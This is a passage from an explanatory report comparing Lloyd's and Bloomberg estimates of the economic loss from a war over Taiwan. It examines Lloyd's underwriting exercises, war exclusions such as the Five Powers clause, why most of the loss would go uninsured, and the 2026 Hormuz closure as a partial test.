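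| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | First year | 5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, war | First year | 9.6% |

Lloyd's average of 11 per cent is close to Bloomberg's 9.6 per cent for a war, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

Bloomberg's estimate covers only the first year, but the damage would last longer. If the world then recovered half of the remaining shortfall each year, the losses over five years would be 9.6, 4.8, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 per cent. These add up to almost 19 per cent of a year's GDP, well above Lloyd's average. A war of only a few months might cost much less, particularly if the fabs survived.

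The wars in the two estimates also differ. American forces fight in Bloomberg's war, so its closest match is Lloyd's severe or extreme level. Lloyd's average also includes the major level, at which the second superpower sends no troops, and Lloyd's has not published the weights it used for each level.

The most important difference between the estimates may be which causes of loss they include. Chips dominate Bloomberg's estimate, whereas Lloyd's attributes the damage mainly to other causes. If Lloyd's left out the chip shock, including it would raise the estimated loss. Adding Bloomberg's blockade loss to Lloyd's average would give about 16 per cent, but this would count some losses twice because both figures include disrupted trade.

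Lloyd's and Bloomberg give Europe a similar share of the global loss, a little over a fifth, but Lloyd's assigns a third to Greater China, while Bloomberg's percentages imply a quarter for China and Taiwan combined. That quarter is about $2.5 trillion, based on a GDP of roughly $20 trillion for China and a little under $1 trillion for Taiwan. Lloyd's may put more of the damage close to the fighting because it models physical destruction, while a chip shortage also affects factories far away.

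## What insurers did about Taiwan, and what they would pay

Before Lloyd's published its 2024 scenario, which named no combatants, it had asked its underwriters about a conflict between China and Taiwan. Patrick Tiernan, then its chief of markets, announced that exercise in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion had left jets stuck in Russia and ships stuck in Ukraine, which led to claims in lines of business that insurers had treated as separate. Tiernan wanted to find similar accumulations of risk before another war. He said Lloyd's "cannot justify delaying this exercise" into the second half of 2023, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd’s plots war games; won’t miss Russia-Ukraine style risks again* (2022).

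### The exercise that named China and Taiwan

Syndicates received the documents in January 2023. CHC Global, a broking and risk advisory firm, had written three cases that it thought could occur within ten years:

- a quarantine, in which a Chinese naval blockade disrupts Taiwan's trade without outright war
- the seizure of outlying islands in a limited military operation
- an amphibious invasion to conquer Taiwan

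Lloyd's asked its syndicates how much they could lose in lines of insurance including marine, aviation and political risk. In the invasion scenario, ships and aircraft at Taiwanese ports and airports could be destroyed and Western countries could impose broad sanctions on China, Insurance Journal reported in August 2023.

The answers varied widely. According to an anonymous source who spoke to Global Reinsurance, one political risk underwriter replied that the only thing to decide was when China would go nuclear. Others said a war would never happen and the exercise was a waste of time.

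Part of this disagreement is about how likely a war is, which has little to do with exposure. An underwriter who thinks an invasion is impossible can still count the insured ships in Taiwanese ports. But that count gives only the most an insurer could lose. To estimate the likely loss, underwriters must also assume which ships and buildings would survive, how far the war would escalate and how long sanctions would last, and they have no similar war to learn from.

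A second anonymous source, at a political risk insurer, spoke of a "5,000% loss ratio", meaning the insurer would pay out £50 in claims for every £1 it collected in premiums.

That ratio can't apply to Lloyd's as a whole. The market wrote £34.7 billion of gross premiums in the first half of 2026, according to *Lloyd’s market delivers solid first half performance* (2026). At that rate, fifty times a full year's premiums would be about £3.5 trillion. The source was probably guessing at the ratio for a small class of business, in which one war could trigger most of the policies at once.

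Lloyd's told Global Reinsurance that it was only collecting data, that the exercise had no underwriting or capital implications, and that it had issued no guidance on reviewing cover. But Tiernan had announced "realistic disaster scenarios", the name of Lloyd's mandatory stress tests, and Lloyd's asked for a further review after the first answers came in that April. An industry source told Reuters that Lloyd's can ask a syndicate to cut its business or hold more capital after adding up the market's exposure to a realistic disaster scenario. There is no public evidence that Lloyd's did so here, but a syndicate that has just told Lloyd's it has a large exposure has a reason to reduce it without being asked.

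### War in the mandatory scenarios

The mandatory scenarios do affect how much risk a syndicate can take. In *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, Lloyd's lists eleven mandatory events, including windstorms, earthquakes, a British flood, terrorism and cyber risks, but no war between states. Political risk is in a specialist group, which syndicates report only if their estimated losses pass a threshold. Each syndicate must also define two scenarios of its own, and one could be a war over Taiwan.

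For most scenarios, Lloyd's caps a syndicate's estimated loss as a share of its required capital and expected profit combined. Before reinsurance the cap is 80 per cent, and after reinsurance it is 30 per cent. But syndicates with their own capital models don't have to apply the caps to the two scenarios they define themselves, so a syndicate could use one of these to report a ruinous loss from a Taiwan war without breaching the caps.

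The 2024 scenario has no such role and contains no estimate of insurance claims. The 2023 exercise collected data on insurers' exposures, but Lloyd's has not published the results.

Lloyd's has since begun to add war to its mandatory scenarios. Lloyd's says in *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance* that it is developing new credit and political risk scenarios to reflect current geopolitical conditions. One is a "South China Sea Limited War", according to *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026), a note from the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for Lloyd's underwriters. Taiwan lies at the northern edge of that sea, but it isn't clear from the scenario's title alone whether the war involves the island.

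The work has been slow, and the Lloyd's Market Association's *Political Risk Committee* (2025) attributes the delays to differing practices among insurers. Lloyd's wants to move from fixed storylines to models that simulate many possible events and their probabilities. These models require more consistent data. The scenarios that syndicates had to forecast for 2027 still included no war between states.

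Under *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), syndicates need Lloyd's express permission to insure war risks, except in some exempted classes. They must also forecast their war exposure by country or region and by class of business. If Taiwan is one of the areas Lloyd's defines, it now routinely collects much of the information it requested in 2023.

### Cover for Taiwan since 2022

Insurers started to cut cover before they received CHC's scenarios. Nick Robson of the broker Marsh said insurers had restricted political risk and credit capacity, the amount they are willing to cover, for China and Taiwan since the third quarter of 2022. China fired missiles into waters off Taiwan that August. The later data request may have sped up these cuts.

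Insurance Journal reported that by August 2023 the cuts had spread to several classes of insurance. Some insurers excluded Taiwan from political risk or political violence policies. Insurers of aircraft war risks raised rates and offered less cover for confiscation, and one American insurer was introducing exclusions for ships sailing to Taiwanese waters. Hiscox, a large Lloyd's insurer, had run its own Taiwan simulations before the Lloyd's exercise and was tightening its policy wording to avoid covering risks unintentionally. The head of Taiwan's Insurance Bureau said that cover had tightened more broadly over two or three years, mainly because of climate change and geopolitical risks such as the war in Ukraine.

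In December 2023 another Marsh broker, Tarique Nageer, told Carrier Management (2023) that available political violence capacity for places like Taiwan had fallen "maybe 50 percent, if not more". This is one broker's impression, but Marsh places enough of this business to notice a large change. An undated article in The Insurer, *Limited PRI appetite for China-Taiwan reflects “genuine concern” over contagion effect*, reports that underwriters also had "very limited appetite" for political risks in mainland China because of the tensions with Taiwan.

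There is little public evidence of the terms insurers offered for Taiwan in 2025 and 2026. (Re)in Asia's *Attritional losses, excess capacity disrupt PV pricing* (2025) reports that political violence capacity was growing worldwide despite rising losses, and that new entrants were holding down prices in the Asia-Pacific region. Taiwanese buyers may have benefited. But an insurer can expand in the region while still tightly limiting its cover for Taiwan, so the regional trend doesn't show that the cuts of 2023 have ended.

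### Why most of the economic loss is uninsured

Insurers would pay at most a small part of the $14.5 trillion in lost output. They pay only when someone has bought a policy that covers the cause of the loss, and only up to the policy's limit.

War exclusions rule out much of the loss that insurers might otherwise pay for. Ordinary property policies don't cover war damage, so a company that wants this cover usually needs political violence insurance, bought separately or added to its property policy. OECD's *Insuring against war* (2026) notes that few insurers sell it and only larger businesses buy it. Specialist insurers cover war damage to ships and aircraft.

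Lloyd's describes several covers that could respond to its 2024 scenario. In a war over Taiwan, each would have important limits:

| Cover | What it could pay for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Political violence | War damage to property and the income lost as a result | Some insurers exclude Taiwan |
| Political risk | Assets that a government seizes, blocked currency, broken contracts | Insurers have cut capacity for China and Taiwan |
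| Marine war | Damaged ships and cargo | Cover ends if the United States and China go to war |
| Aviation war | Destroyed, seized or stranded aircraft | Insurers have reduced cover for confiscation; policies usually exclude war between major powers |
| Trade credit | Invoices that customers fail to pay | Sales that never took place leave no invoice to insure |
| Contingent business interruption | Income lost because a supplier or customer is disrupted | The cause usually has to be damage of a kind the policy covers |

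The limit on marine cover comes from the Five Powers clause, which dates from the years after 1945. Kilpatrick (2024) explains in *Revisiting the Five-Powers War Risk Exclusion* that standard policies exclude losses from a war between any of China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, and end automatically when such a war breaks out. Taiwan is not listed, so a Chinese attack on Taiwan alone would leave cover in place, but American intervention would end it.

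Insured losses therefore need not grow with the size of the war. If the superpowers in the 2024 scenario are the United States and China, shipowners could probably keep their war cover at the major level, where the second superpower sends no troops. At the severe and extreme levels, which cost the world most, marine insurers would avoid paying many of the later claims. They would probably still owe for ships hit before American forces joined, so a great deal of money could depend on the date when war between the two countries began.

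It may be hard to tell when such a war has begun. The Lloyd's Market Association is reviewing the clause. Under draft wordings, cyber attacks, drone incursions and undersea sabotage would not trigger it by themselves. Cueto reports in *Lloyd's moves to redefine war as grey-zone conflict exposes gaps* that the association is also considering an independent panel to decide whether a conflict counts as war. An American court might ignore the panel's ruling, and insurers would not have to adopt the new clause.

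An earlier dispute suggests that insurers could pay more than they expect. The drugmaker Merck claimed on its insurance after the NotPetya cyber attack of 2017, which American authorities linked to Russia's military. Its insurers cited a war exclusion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion required actual military action. The parties settled in 2024 for a reported $1.4 billion. In the Lloyd's scenario, cyber attacks accompany the invasion, so companies far from the fighting might make similar claims, though insurers may have tightened their policy wording since.

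The other dispute concerns aircraft stranded in Russia. *War and Political Risk* (2026), a review by the law firm Stewarts, recounts English litigation over six claims by leasing companies, in which war-risk cover did apply. An owner can therefore have a claim even if the aircraft has not been bombed. If sanctions cut China off as they did Russia, foreign lessors could lose access to many more aircraft, because Chinese airlines have much larger fleets. Whether insurers paid could again depend on whether the United States had entered the war.

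Contingent business interruption cover matters most for chips, but it is probably the weakest protection on the list. Lloyd's writes that it can protect businesses when a conflict stops a supplier from delivering, but companies usually buy it as an extension of property insurance. A German carmaker, for example, might have to stop production because it can't get Taiwanese chips. If a missile destroyed the chip factory, the insurer could normally reject the claim under the war exclusion. If a blockade stopped the chips from leaving an intact factory, there would be no property damage to trigger the cover. Bloomberg Economics attributed most of the cost of a blockade to chips, so the largest part of that loss may be among the least insured.

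Trade disruption insurance covers political risks and unstable supply chains more directly. Lloyd's thinks it could be used more widely, which suggests that many companies don't have it.

Insurers can also create new cover once a war has started. In Ukraine, they did so for grain ships and, from May 2024, for goods travelling overland. Such schemes help trade resume, but they don't pay for earlier losses.

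### How insurers and analysts received the 2024 scenario

Little independent assessment of the scenario seems to exist. Carrier Management summarised Lloyd's pages at length, including their list of useful insurance products. Actuarial Post's *Geopolitical conflict scenario exposes over USD14tn loss* repeated the press release almost word for word. Insurance Business' *Lloyd's outlines $14.5 trillion risk from trade disruption scenario* also relied on the release, and quoted Rebekah Clement, Lloyd's corporate affairs director, on the value of insurance against delays at suppliers and trading partners. None of the three publications tested the model or discussed how much of the loss insurers would pay.

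The trade press has repeatedly printed the $14.5 trillion figure, but its coverage adds no support for it. The coverage also passed on Lloyd's case for buying insurance but left out the conditions that would limit a claim. Lloyd's has a commercial interest in making that case because its syndicates sell the insurance.

### The Strait of Hormuz as a partial test

The Iran war, which began in February 2026, offers some evidence of what insurers pay when a war closes a major sea lane. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz by attacking ships that tried to cross without its permission, according to The Business Times' *Risk of a big war insurance claim is rising*. Similarly, in the 2024 scenario, the invader bars ships from a lane unless its navy agrees.

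War cover remained available but became expensive and restrictive. In March, Marsh (2026) reported quotes for the strait of 0.18 and 0.75 per cent of a ship's value, or $180,000 and $750,000 for a ship worth $100 million. The quotes were valid for only 48 hours, and insurers required ships to have no American, British or Israeli interests. Few ships were crossing in any case, so the price of insurance was only one obstacle to trade.

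Governments and insurers then added capacity. The United States created a $20 billion maritime insurance facility in March and doubled it in April, with the insurer Chubb as lead underwriter. In June, Chubb and a group of Lloyd's syndicates launched a separate consortium that offers up to $200 million each for damage to ships, shipowners' liabilities and cargo (Insurance Journal, *Chubb Leads New Lloyd's War Risk Consortium for Hormuz Shipping*, 2026).

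In September Lloyd's put its losses from the Iran war at £1.4 billion. Its chief financial officer, Jim Bichard, called this "a very initial estimate" in an interview (Garlick 2026, *Lloyd's £1.4bn Iran war loss estimate is largely based on exposures*). Few detailed claims had arrived from the region, so much of the total was a reserve for losses that had probably happened but nobody had yet reported. The losses came from marine war policies and from political violence and terrorism policies, which cover damage on land.

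The estimate equals about 4 per cent of the premiums Lloyd's wrote in the first half of 2026. Claims and expenses in that period took up 90.8 per cent of premiums, so the market still made an underwriting profit. Yet the closure had cut off supplies of oil, gas, fertiliser and industrial chemicals, and the International Monetary Fund had warned of a possible global recession. A closed sea lane can evidently do serious economic harm at a cost Lloyd's can easily absorb.

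A war over Taiwan could do even more harm. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that chips are harder to stockpile or replace than oil and gas, because a company that changes its chip supplier may have to redesign software and certify its products again. The argument is plausible, but the paper takes its numbers from Bloomberg, so it isn't an independent estimate. It gives no comparable figure for the Hormuz closure, and it appeared in April, when nobody knew how long the closure would last. It also claims that building alternative chip supplies will take decades, much longer than the five to seven years that TSMC's chief executive gave for a new technology.

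The United States' war with Iran did not trigger the clause that would end marine cover in a war between the United States and China, because Iran isn't one of the five powers. Marine insurers might therefore pay less over Taiwan than the economic damage would suggest, but insurers of aircraft, credit and property on land could pay much more than they have for Iran.

Insurers could also lose money without paying a claim, because they invest their premiums in bonds and shares, and war exclusions don't protect those investments from a market crash. In March 2026 the rating agency Fitch called the initial losses from the Iran war "manageable" but warned that a long conflict or wider financial instability could strain insurers' capital, as Law360's *Fitch flags Iran war risk exposure for London market* (2026) reports.
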